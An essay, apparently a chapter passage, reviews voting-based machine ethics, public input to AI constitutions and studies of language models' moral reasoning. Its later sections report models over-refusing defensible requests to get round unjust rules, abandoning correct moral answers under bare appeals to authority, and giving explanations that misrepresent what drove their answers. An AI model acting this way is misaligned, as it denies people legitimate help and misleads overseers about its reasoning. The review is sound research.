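The best-known aggregation system in machine ethics, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), grew out of the Moral Machine. The paper proposes combining people's opinions because philosophers have never agreed on which moral principles are correct. A car will meet dilemmas that nobody has voted on, so the system first learns how each person would vote.

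It describes each possible outcome of a crash with 23 numbers, which include how many of each of 20 kinds of character would die and whether they are crossing legally. A voter's model has one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to give the outcome a score. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model also adds random noise. If one outcome scores 0.5 higher than another, the voter should choose it about 69% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to about 98%. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

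The researchers built 1.3 million of these models from 18.3 million answers. A car could not consult them all in the split second before a crash, so the researchers averaged the weights into a single model in advance. The car picks the outcome that scores highest in the averaged model. They intend this method only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules accept the same winner once the voters have been summarised in this way. They regard this as an advantage because nobody has to choose between the rules. But the rules agree only because the average has removed the divisions between voters. Suppose 100 people rank six options. Eighty put X first and Y second, while twenty put Y first and X last. If only first places count, X wins by 80 to 20. The Borda count gives 5 points for a first place,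 4 for a second and so on down to 0, so Y wins with 420 points to X's 400. It takes into account that twenty people strongly object to X while the other eighty would be nearly as happy with Y. An averaged model describes one imaginary voter with some random variation, so it cannot contain two opposing groups. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a small number of models might represent the voters better than one, but their proof would not apply to such a mixture.

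They tested the shortcut on 3,000 cases. The averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over a sample of the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes and 95.1% of choices among ten. These figures measure only how closely the shortcut reproduces the election. The individual models are also rough, since each visitor answered only about 14 questions.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for a widely shared prejudice, as Talat and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) still looks for rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate moral truth.

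### Eighty people against twenty

Suppose 100 residents of a housing block let software settle ten questions about their shared spaces, and 80 of them disagree with the other 20 on every question. If the software follows the majority each time, the minority loses all ten decisions, even though every vote counts equally. A proportional rule would give the minority its choice on two of them.

It matters which two votes the twenty win. If they use wheelchairs, they might win the votes on the colour of the front door and the choice of gardener but lose the vote on a ramp. The software could let each group win the votes it cares about most, but people would then have to report how much each question matters to them, and they could exaggerate.

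Proportionality is also the wrong standard for some questions. If the twenty want to ban Roma families from the laundry room, they have no claim to win a fifth of the time. And if the eighty want to ban the twenty, the twenty need a right that no vote can override. In Pettit's terms, a group that wins two questions out of ten is still exposed to the majority's unchecked power on the other eight, which is serious if those questions concern basic liberties.

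Averaging people's weights might seem better for minorities than taking a majority vote on each question. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how much a minority would get from averaging. Their model has a majority and a disadvantaged minority, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow. The arrows point in similar directions if the groups usually agree and in opposite directions if they never do. The average arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 20%, the model gives these results when everyone answers honestly.

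| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those cases that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 17% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 15.6% |
| 83% | 6.0% |

The minority always wins less than its 20% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. Only the direction of the average arrow affects decisions, and when the two groups' arrows point almost opposite ways, the minority's arrows mainly shorten the average and hardly turn it.

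People may also answer strategically. The twenty could try to turn the average further by reporting more extreme views than they hold, but the eighty can do the same in the other direction. If each of the twenty pushes sideways with a strength of 1, each of the eighty has to push back with a strength of only ¼ to make the average point exactly where the eighty wanted, because 80 × ¼ = 20.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. They look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every disputed case. None exists if the groups are nearly opposite in their views and close in size. With a minority of 20%, there is no equilibrium only if the groups disagree on about 92% of cases or more.

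The result about strategy probably matters little for the Moral Machine, whose visitors had nothing to gain by misreporting their views. It is more relevant to systems that distribute something the voters want. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group could misreport strategically without coordinating, if they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. The result for honest answers is more troubling because it doesn't depend on anyone misreporting. Real groups are less uniform than those in the model, which would change the figures, but the researchers expect the basic problem to remain.

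They compare two main alternatives. The first takes the median of each weight separately. An individual then gains nothing by lying, but in the two-group model the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest, because the median voter always belongs to the majority. The second, randomised dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a minority of 20% wins 20% of disputed cases on average.

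The result also depends on how often the software chooses at random. If it picks one resident of the housing block to settle all ten questions, the twenty have a 20% chance of winning everything and an 80% chance of winning nothing. If it picks again for each question, they win two on average and have about an 11% chance of winning nothing. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance, and Feffer and colleagues accept that people might not want a stranger's opinions to settle matters of life and death. They conclude that better voting rules cannot reconcile conflicting values by themselves, and that people also need ways to debate those values.

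### Volunteers, food banks and an algorithm

One early project kept the idea of an election but used different voters. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers collect surplus food from donors and drive it to recipients such as food pantries. The nonprofit has to decide where each donation goes, and the nearest recipient may not be the neediest. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff to design an algorithm for these decisions, which they describe in *WeBuildAI*.

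Each participant built a model of their own views on how to balance fairness against efficiency. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The system keeps the models separate, so one group's strong objections can still affect the result. The models were also better informed than those from the Moral Machine. Noothigattu, who worked on both projects, and colleagues report that a few dozen participants voted, many comparing up to 100 pairs of options, and that the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

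In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants also considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions. A survey of strangers could not have produced results this good, because the voters knew the work and would be affected by the outcome.

The test on past data does not show how the algorithm would perform over years of use, when participants might learn to answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues point out that switching from averaging to a Borda count doesn't necessarily prevent strategic answers. The four groups of participants also left out the people who eat the food, except to the extent that the food pantries represented them. A pantry manager may know a lot about local hunger but still prefer deliveries at times that suit the staff.

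### Asking the public to write the rules

A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so its developer cannot easily identify a few dozen people whom it affects. One response is to let the public write the model's general principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one model on principles from the public and another on Anthropic's own, and otherwise trained the two identically.

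They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company could not balance the sample by race, and the researchers excluded people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, leaving 275.

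The process used a more demanding selection rule than the kind of majority rule *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, with about two-thirds in one and one-third in the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, about 76% of all participants would support the statement, but it would score only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The cut-off was about 0.72, so each group had something close to a veto.

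Only groups that the software detects can veto a statement. Suppose that 5% of participants use wheelchairs, spread evenly across the two groups, and they all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Then 95% of each group accepts the statement, and it passes easily with a score of 0.90. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their analysis cannot show whether anything like this happened.

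A rule that requires such broad agreement also tends to exclude contested political principles. The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and another about correcting historical injustices. Neither is among the 75 principles in the final constitution, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why. A statement could fail because one group opposed it, or because only 84% of each group agreed, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.71. The public may therefore have liked both statements fairly well. The principles that passed include treating everyone equally, avoiding racism and sexism, and being accessible to people with disabilities, as well as less political ones such as being friendly and not being scary.

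People outside the United States had no vote. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. The company's list, written by a small group of employees, has three principles about not offending people from non-Western cultures or backgrounds and one about people from countries that are less industrialised, rich or capitalistic. The public's list, drawn from a representative sample of Americans, has no equivalent, although one of the starting statements said the AI should respect non-Western perspectives.

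The public's principles changed the model. Huang and colleagues tested both models for reliance on stereotypes by asking questions without giving enough information to answer them. The model trained on public principles showed less bias than the other in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models scored almost equally on general knowledge and mathematics.

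The public's list worked better on that test, but public involvement may not have been the reason. The lists also differed in length and style, and the public's list more often described good behaviour than bad. An expert who wrote a principle about disability might have achieved the same improvement. The test also did not cover structural injustice, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

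### Deliberation with marginalised groups

A representative sample contains few members of any small group, and a vote gives them little chance to explain their views. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) therefore recruited only from groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States. Their 44 participants met in eight online focus groups, two each for women, African Americans, Latino people and Southeast Asians.

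The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, first asked experts on hate speech to list the kinds of abuse each community faces. They then used one language model to provoke another into producing replies on those themes, and selected examples that seemed neither harmless nor plainly abusive. Participants rated these replies for appropriateness, gave their reasons and discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the discussions into rules for chatbots, had experts on the communities review the rules, and compared them with three sets of rules from AI developers.

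In such a discussion, a participant can explain why a remark that looks polite to an outsider is insulting, whereas a voter can only choose an option. Because the groups were separate, nobody had to defend their experience against a majority who did not share it. But 44 people cannot represent four communities that contain many millions, and the researchers chose those communities partly because it was feasible to recruit from them. They also chose toxic speech as the subject, so the discussions were more likely to produce rules about insults than about evictions or dismissals.

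Participants judged sample replies, while the researchers decided how to word the rules. The study produced a method, a set of rules and a comparison, but did not retrain a model on the results, so its influence depended on whether a developer adopted the rules.

### The values inside a search for agreement

Moderated discussions are slow and expensive, so Google DeepMind has also tried to automate the moderator. Its Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people with opposing political views write a joint statement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, describes how it works. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how much each participant will agree with each draft. Participants rank the drafts,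 comment on the winner and then rank revised versions. Like Noothigattu and colleagues' system, the machine uses a model of each person to predict their votes, but the participants also vote.

The Habermas Machine's designers tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and reported that it helped groups find common ground. Palomo Hernández objects that the design reflects a narrow idea of democracy. Participants never speak to one another, so they cannot question each other's reasons or form an alliance. They only write twice and rank twice. The process always ends with a winning statement, never with a finding that the two sides cannot agree. Palomo Hernández reads Habermas as accepting that good deliberation can end in disagreement.

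The rule for choosing drafts also involves a moral decision. An early version chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Suppose that in a group of ten, eight people would rate one draft 7 out of 7 and two would rate it 1, while all ten would rate another draft 5. The averages are 5.8 and 5, so the machine would pick the first draft, which two people reject. A rule that prioritised the least satisfied person would pick the second. The designers reported that the two rules gave similar results in practice. That may be true of the groups they studied, but in a group where the results differ, choosing by the average could still override a minority.

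Somebody must also set the questions. A language model generated them from the designers' examples, and the designers removed questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández points out that the examples covered horoscopes and corporate taxes but not, for instance, the regulation of large technology companies. This objection applies more to the experiments than to the machine, because participants could choose their own questions, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges. Human moderators can also push too hard for agreement, and a group that wants a joint statement may reasonably use a tool that helps write one.

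The emphasis on agreement is most worrying when one side has power over the other. Suppose Beth and her colleagues use the machine to discuss dismissals with their employer, who can dismiss any of them at will. Everyone might accept a statement that managers should treat staff with respect. The employer would probably reject one that gave staff the right to appeal to a tribunal, so the search for common ground would favour the weaker statement. Only the workers need the talks to succeed, because the employer keeps the power to dismiss them if the talks fail. The machine could treat every opinion equally and still produce an agreement that left the employer's domination of the workers unchanged.

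### Who can ignore the result?

The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which consultation makes a project look democratic without changing who controls it. Bergman and colleagues similarly warn that participation in their own field can be extractive when communities supply knowledge and the developer gets most of the benefit. Huang and colleagues draw on a paper by Abeba Birhane and others to distinguish inclusion from participation. Millions of people are included in a language model because it learned from their writing, but this gives them no say in what it does.

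The Anthropic experiment gave its participants more influence than that. The research team, which included Anthropic staff, told them in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and their votes determined most of one model's constitution. But the team chose whom to ask, wrote the opening statements, removed some of the replies and set the cut-off. Huang and colleagues admit that the method did not cover the company's organisation or governance, and that it could distract people from those questions.

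Anthropic also remained free to write a different constitution afterwards. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the current document for the company's Claude models, lists Amanda Askell as the main author in its acknowledgements and credits many contributors inside and outside the company. The public exercise may have influenced this document, but the participants could not require the company to include anything. On Pettit's account, a company that follows the public's wishes only while it chooses to resembles the kindly landlord who could evict a tenant at any time.

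This objection applies to advisory participation, but binding forms exist. Lee and colleagues distinguish forums where people only express opinions, groups that give advice, and arrangements in which people's choices directly determine policy. They designed WeBuildAI as the third kind, since the participants' models vote on every donation. But the result is still a recommendation to the nonprofit's staff, who could presumably overrule it.

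German employment law provides a stronger example. Employee-elected works councils have a legal right of co-determination over technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. An employer cannot introduce such a system without the council's agreement or a decision by a conciliation committee. The right does not depend on the employer's goodwill, and it covers the use of a particular system, which matters more to most workers than the general principles behind it. Tech Policy Press's *Participatory AI: Forging Shared Frameworks for Action* similarly argues that effective participation needs a clear target, such as a specific model, regulation or deployment that the public could change.

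Another approach is to give communities their own models. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the public vote with Anthropic, has developed a way for any group to write a constitution for an open model, through its *Community Models* project. A group that holds a copy of such a model can keep using it without the original developer's permission, but the group controls only its own copy. For example, a tenants' association could train a model to treat eviction as a serious harm, but the landlord could still use a different model to choose tenants.

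Binding participation also doesn't stop a majority from overriding a minority. A works council decides by majority vote, so it could approve a scheduling system that suited most employees but made the job impossible for the few who care for a disabled relative. Those few would still need a right to challenge the system, and neither the employer nor their colleagues should be able to remove that right.

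## How language models reason about injustice

The systems described so far mostly accept narrow kinds of input, such as a pair of pictures, a short phrase or a list of numbers. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, accepts any text, and people increasingly ask such models about everyday moral problems. A tenant can describe a dispute with her landlord in her own words, including things he did ten years ago and the harm he could still do to her. Her description can give the model facts about history and power that the other systems leave out, but the model may still fail to use them or give them the wrong weight.

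### From text to verdict

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. To predict well, the model has to learn a good deal about what people condemn and why. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge inside 14 models, seven with only this initial training and seven trained further to follow instructions.

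A language model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers. Yu and colleagues averaged these numbers over descriptions that involved one moral concern, such as care, and subtracted the average for other descriptions. If the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for care and (2, 2) for the rest, the difference would be (3, 0). They used this difference as a direction and could measure how far any new sentence lay along it. The directions matched how people had labelled Reddit posts, and adding a direction to a model's internal numbers shifted its moral judgements predictably. Much of this structure was present before further training, which altered parts of it.

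The study covered five concerns from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Domination is not one of them, and the theory treats authority as something people value rather than as a danger.

Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. People or other models compare its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers may also write principles to guide the comparisons, as in Constitutional AI. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that if raters reward answers that mention human rights and universal principles, a model can learn to use those words whenever a question looks like a moral dilemma, whether or not they help to resolve it.

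Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has written "the tenants could lose their homes" may reach a different verdict from one that has not. But the written reasoning does not reliably show how the model reached its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations misrepresented what had determined their answers.

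All this weakens the representation objection. A function of outcomes alone cannot distinguish Beth's situation from Ana's, but a language model's input can include the sentence "her employer can dismiss her at will", and nobody has to design a category for it in advance. Researchers could also apply Yu and colleagues' method to domination. They would write many pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether anyone can block the powerful party, then check whether the resulting direction separates new cases, including ones described without words like "tribunal". Success would show that a model represents unchecked power, but not that it treats such power as a wrong.

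Someone still has to describe the situation to the model. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, observes that anyone who has summarised a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters. Like Beth with her question to Delphi, a tenant whose friends all have insecure leases may not think to mention that hers is insecure too.

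### A rent strike, described twice

Suppose someone asks a model whether forty tenants in one building were wrong to stop paying the rent their leases require. Without knowing more, a sensible adviser would say that people should generally keep their agreements, and would ask why the tenants stopped.

Now suppose the description is longer. The heating has failed every winter for six years, and the landlord has refused repeated written requests to replace the boiler. The leases run from month to month, and he can end any of them without giving a reason. He declined to renew the leases of two tenants soon after they called a housing inspector.

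A good reasoner would notice that the landlord has also failed to keep his side of the bargain. Under the leases, anyone who complained alone could lose her home, which explains why the tenants acted together and why six years of relative quiet is poor evidence that they were content. Even if the two departures had nothing to do with the inspector, the other tenants had reason to fear that they did.

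A good reasoner would still ask whether the tenants are keeping the unpaid rent in a separate account, what the local law allows, and whether the inspector ever reported. It would also ask whether all forty joined freely or some felt pressed by their neighbours, and what the landlord could afford. McKeown's categories, as *The Benchmark Trap* sets them out, are useful here. If the landlord has the money and has not bothered to spend it, the injustice is avoidable. If he leaves the building cold to drive out tenants and raise the rent, it is deliberate. If he is nearly bankrupt, more of the responsibility may lie with the city, which could enforce its housing rules or lend him the money.

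The reasoner then has to weigh all this, and the same fact can count both for and against a strike. Insecure leases strengthen the tenants' complaint, but they also make a strike more dangerous, especially for a tenant with small children and no savings. A reasoner could therefore conclude that the strike is justified and still advise that tenant not to join it.

### Right answers and moral competence

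A model might give a good answer about the strike because it recognised these reasons, or because its training text contained many sympathetic articles about rent strikes. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026; described by May's university in UAB Reporter, 2026), distinguishes moral competence from moral performance, which is simply producing appropriate answers. A competent model produces them *because of* the considerations that make them appropriate. The difference matters when a model is given a case unlike those in its training data, since good past answers are then a weaker guide to what it will do.

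Haas and colleagues want testers to write new cases, because models have probably been trained on the familiar ones and the commentary on them. They also want testers to vary each case in many ways, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model would take the party into account and ignore the day. Moral norms also differ between cultures, and Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve that problem.

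The rent strike could be varied in the same way.

| Change to the description | Should it affect the assessment? |
|---|---|
| The landlord refused repairs for six years, not six weeks | Yes, because milder steps have had time to fail |
| The landlord can end a lease only for a reason that a court accepts | Yes, because tenants could complain more safely |
| The tenants spend the unpaid rent instead of setting it aside | Yes, because the landlord may never recover it |
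| The landlord is a woman, not a man | No |
| The tenant who asks writes clumsily | No |
| The question mentions an unpleasant smell on the bus that morning | No |

A model can fail by responding to the last three changes or by ignoring the first three. Most recent experiments test whether models respond to the last three, but critics of machine ethics worry mainly that models will ignore the first three.

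### Changes that should make no difference

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) tested whether language models' judgments of fairness depend on who a sentence is about. They took 550 sentences about what people deserve, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", from the justice section of the ETHICS dataset. They wrote 27 versions of each, changing only the pronoun, the name, the number of people or the stated gender. Nine models then labelled all 14,850 sentences fair or unfair.

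The models tended to favour non-binary people and disfavour men. Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate model, was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair if it was about one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9% more likely to call a sentence unfair if it addressed a group of men. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the models learned these patterns from their training text and from later attempts to align them with human values.

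The pattern is hard to defend as a rough correction for discrimination against non-binary people, because the sentences mention no discrimination and some make bad claims, such as that someone deserves a pet despite being irresponsible. Grok was also slightly less accurate on sentences about non-binary people (73.7%) than on those about women (76.6%). Favouring a group regardless of the facts of a case is a poor substitute for recognising what has happened to that group. The models had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning, and most were small or old, so the figures may not apply to current models that are allowed to explain their answers.

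Models' judgments of longer stories are unstable in a different way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models decided who was at fault, then judged each dispute again after changes that preserved the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as a different weather report, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since verdicts varied in 4 to 13% of cases when nothing in the story changed. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. These versions also removed the forum's distinctive language, so part of the effect may come from the change of genre.

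The verdicts depended most on how the question was asked. The researchers compared prompts that requested the verdict before the explanation, requested the explanation first, or put the instructions in a separate message. On average, two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* likewise found that very subtle changes to the labels in Moral Machine dilemmas could alter the conclusions about a model's preferences.

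If the form of a story affects a model's verdict, people with education and professional help gain an advantage unrelated to the merits of their case. A landlord can pay a solicitor to write a calm account in the third person, while a tenant may type her own on a phone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also raise this concern. However, their results don't show which style gets the more favourable verdict, and attempts at persuasion could fail, as narrators who added that they had done nothing wrong often received more blame.

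Irrelevant emotional context can also affect a model's moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) preceded moral questions with short texts or pictures that were pleasant, such as a description of a picnic, or unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. In cases with a clear right answer, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that a small Llama model would choose it by about 30 percentage points on average. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. The effects on GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, were consistently smaller.

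Lazar reports a more encouraging experiment. His group asked models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added noise, including some distractors of this kind. The capable models listed much the same features as before, although the noise badly disrupted a very small model's answers. The two findings are compatible, since a model could identify every relevant fact and still weigh them differently because of a bad smell. Model size may also explain much of the difference.

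### Giving way to pressure

People also argue with chatbots, and a good adviser should accept corrections but resist mistakes. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on this, using 972,000 responses. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers added a remark that experts or most people favoured one of them, without giving a reason. They measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer when the remark favoured the right one, and how often it abandoned a right answer when the remark favoured the wrong one. The first rate divided by the second is above 1 if the model follows good advice more readily than bad.

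On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. Across the nine models, this ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions but 1.04 for moral ones. On moral questions, the models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones. When Kim and Flanigan asked them to reason step by step, both rates rose to about 51%. Telling them to judge independently lowered both to about 17%, so neither instruction made the models more selective about which answers they changed.

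Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models are insensitive to the direction of moral pressure, but one of their results weakens this conclusion. Before any pressure, the models chose the benchmark's moral answer only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark, dividing them into "right" and "wrong" is almost random, so we should not expect the model to behave differently in the two groups. The score is also oddly low given that three of these models, including GPT-4o mini, scored between 64% and 69% in Fernandes and colleagues' study on sentences from one section of the same dataset. The mix of questions or the two-option format may have caused the difference.

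This problem doesn't affect the simpler finding that models often changed a moral answer because of a bare appeal to experts or the majority. The rate at which they abandoned right answers ranged from about 10% to 68%. Some people can make such appeals more easily than others. The landlord can truthfully write that his lawyers consider the strike wrong, and in a town that despises Roma people, a prejudiced neighbour can truthfully write that most people agree with him. A model that changes its answer because of remarks like these would reproduce the majority's prejudice even if its first answer had been free of it.

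### The dispute over moral reasoning

Some researchers take these failures as a sign that language models imitate moral reasoning without doing it well. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal food or break a promise, and classified more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest ones abstract principles. About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, but 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6, regardless of the model's size and nearly regardless of the dilemma.

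Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models reproduce the style of mature reasoning without the development that normally produces it. Their evidence is suggestive, but there is no obvious reason to expect a machine that learned from philosophers' writing to pass through the human stages of moral development, and an argument can be good regardless of how its author learned to make it. A more direct sign of a problem is that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage.

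Kohlberg's scale can also give high scores to answers that overlook oppression, because its top stages reward appeals to universal principles. Mills complained that philosophers with good universal principles had overlooked actual domination. Similarly, an answer about the rent strike could score highly by appealing to human dignity and the social contract without mentioning the leases.

*MoReBench* (2025) examines the content of the reasoning more closely. For each of 1,000 cases, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, and a language model checked how many an answer met. Leading models scored about 60 to 75 out of 100, which many readers took as a sign of weakness.

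Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, disagree. The philosophers had been asked to list everything a good analysis should cover, but the models had been asked only to analyse the case. Nobody had measured how human analysts would score on the models' task. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to list criteria too, and on a sample of 100 cases, lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should be general enough for most good answers to meet it. After they had models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

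This is good evidence that the original scores understated models' knowledge, but weaker evidence that models reason well. Making criteria more general also makes them easier to meet, and afterwards Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4. An even smaller Llama model wrote lists that covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. The test probably measures whether a model can name plausible considerations, since tiny models do almost as well as the best ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is different from building them into a sound argument, and that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

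Zhu and Lazar also counted the criteria that appeared only in the philosophers' lists or only in the models', using 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most criteria that models had missed. The models had more than twice as many unique criteria overall, 5,748 to 2,542. They raised dignity and humiliation far more often, and also had many more criteria about balanced framing and practical steps. But institutional, social and public effects made up 198 of the philosophers' unique criteria (about 8%) and only 135 of the models' (about 2%). Critics of machine ethics would expect this gap, though the categories are rough, a language model assigned them, and the count pools lists by 11 models.

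In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did well compared with lay people and philosophers on standard short cases, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed in with other details. Lazar, a co-author, now thinks newer models have largely overcome this, at least in written cases. A tenant's file with six years of letters about boilers, parking and bins would be a harder test than a case written for an experiment.

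### Rules that do not deserve obedience

The experiment closest to the rent strike tests whether models can tell a rule that deserves obedience from one that does not. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some requests involved a just rule. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a good reason to be an exception. Several of the possible faults matter for domination, such as having no way to appeal or a burden that falls systematically on one group. Landlords made the rules in 83 cases, and one example is a group of tenants who publicly refuse to pay a rent increase they consider unfair.

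The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions across seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests where breaking the rule was defensible, compared with 4.2% of those where it was not. Some refusals were reasonable because the help would have required dangerous knowledge. When the researchers excluded those requests, models still refused 59.6% of the defensible ones.

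The models often noticed the problem with the rule. In 57.5% of the defensible cases they discussed whether it deserved obedience, but most of them still declined to help. Human checkers thought the automated judge had counted such discussion too generously, so the true figure is probably lower. The result still suggests that what a model says about an injustice can be a poor predictor of whether it will help the person who suffers it.

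The models also differed greatly. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with only 7.7 to 10.8% of defensible requests. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade just rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at distinguishing just rules from those that could defensibly be evaded. Claude and Gemini made this distinction best.

The headline refusal rate of 75.4% needs careful reading because Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it offered sympathy or legal alternatives but no way round the rule. The address of a free housing lawyer might help a tenant more than instructions for withholding rent. But advice to appeal is useless in the cases where no appeal exists.

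The choice of cases also limits what the study can establish about structural injustice. The researchers screened out any case unless a politically moderate observer would *immediately* agree that the rule was unjust. Before sexual harassment had a name, many cases of it would have failed that test. The researchers also classed landlords and employers as authorities that people choose to deal with. Sandy chose her new landlord in that sense, but only because she could afford nothing else near her work.

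Most importantly, the just and unjust rules appear in different stories. None of the studies discussed here takes one case and adds a history of mistreatment or an unchecked power while keeping the act the same. Two other studies come close. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies features known to change human judgements, including emotion, the closeness of the people involved and how an outcome is described. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes 15 stories that leave out cues about institutions. Neither set of changes would distinguish Ana's situation from Beth's. The performance objection therefore remains largely untested for language models in the respect that matters most to the critics.

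Such a test would not be hard to build. Lazar describes how his group checked whether models' preferences are coherent. They wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each with a little more of some feature that makes an outcome better, and had models compare every rung with the same set of alternatives. A coherent model should prefer each rung more often than the one below it. The best models scored between 70 and 80%, and a model without further training scored 10%. A ladder for domination could range from a landlord who must persuade a court before he ends a lease to one who can change the locks tonight. The landlord would behave equally politely on every rung.

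### Written principles about power

Developers can also tell a model directly what to care about. The best-known examples are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Lazar considers Anthropic's approach much better. He thinks it relies on open-ended moral reasoning, while OpenAI's document teaches its models to defer to authority. He suggests this deference is probably why GPT-5.4 refused so often.

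That explanation is plausible but unproven. The companies' models differ in many ways besides these documents, and Lazar was surprised that Gemini did well, because its developer's training approach is not public and seems less centred on moral reasoning than Anthropic's. He also co-wrote the refusal study, so his essay interprets its results rather than independently supporting them.

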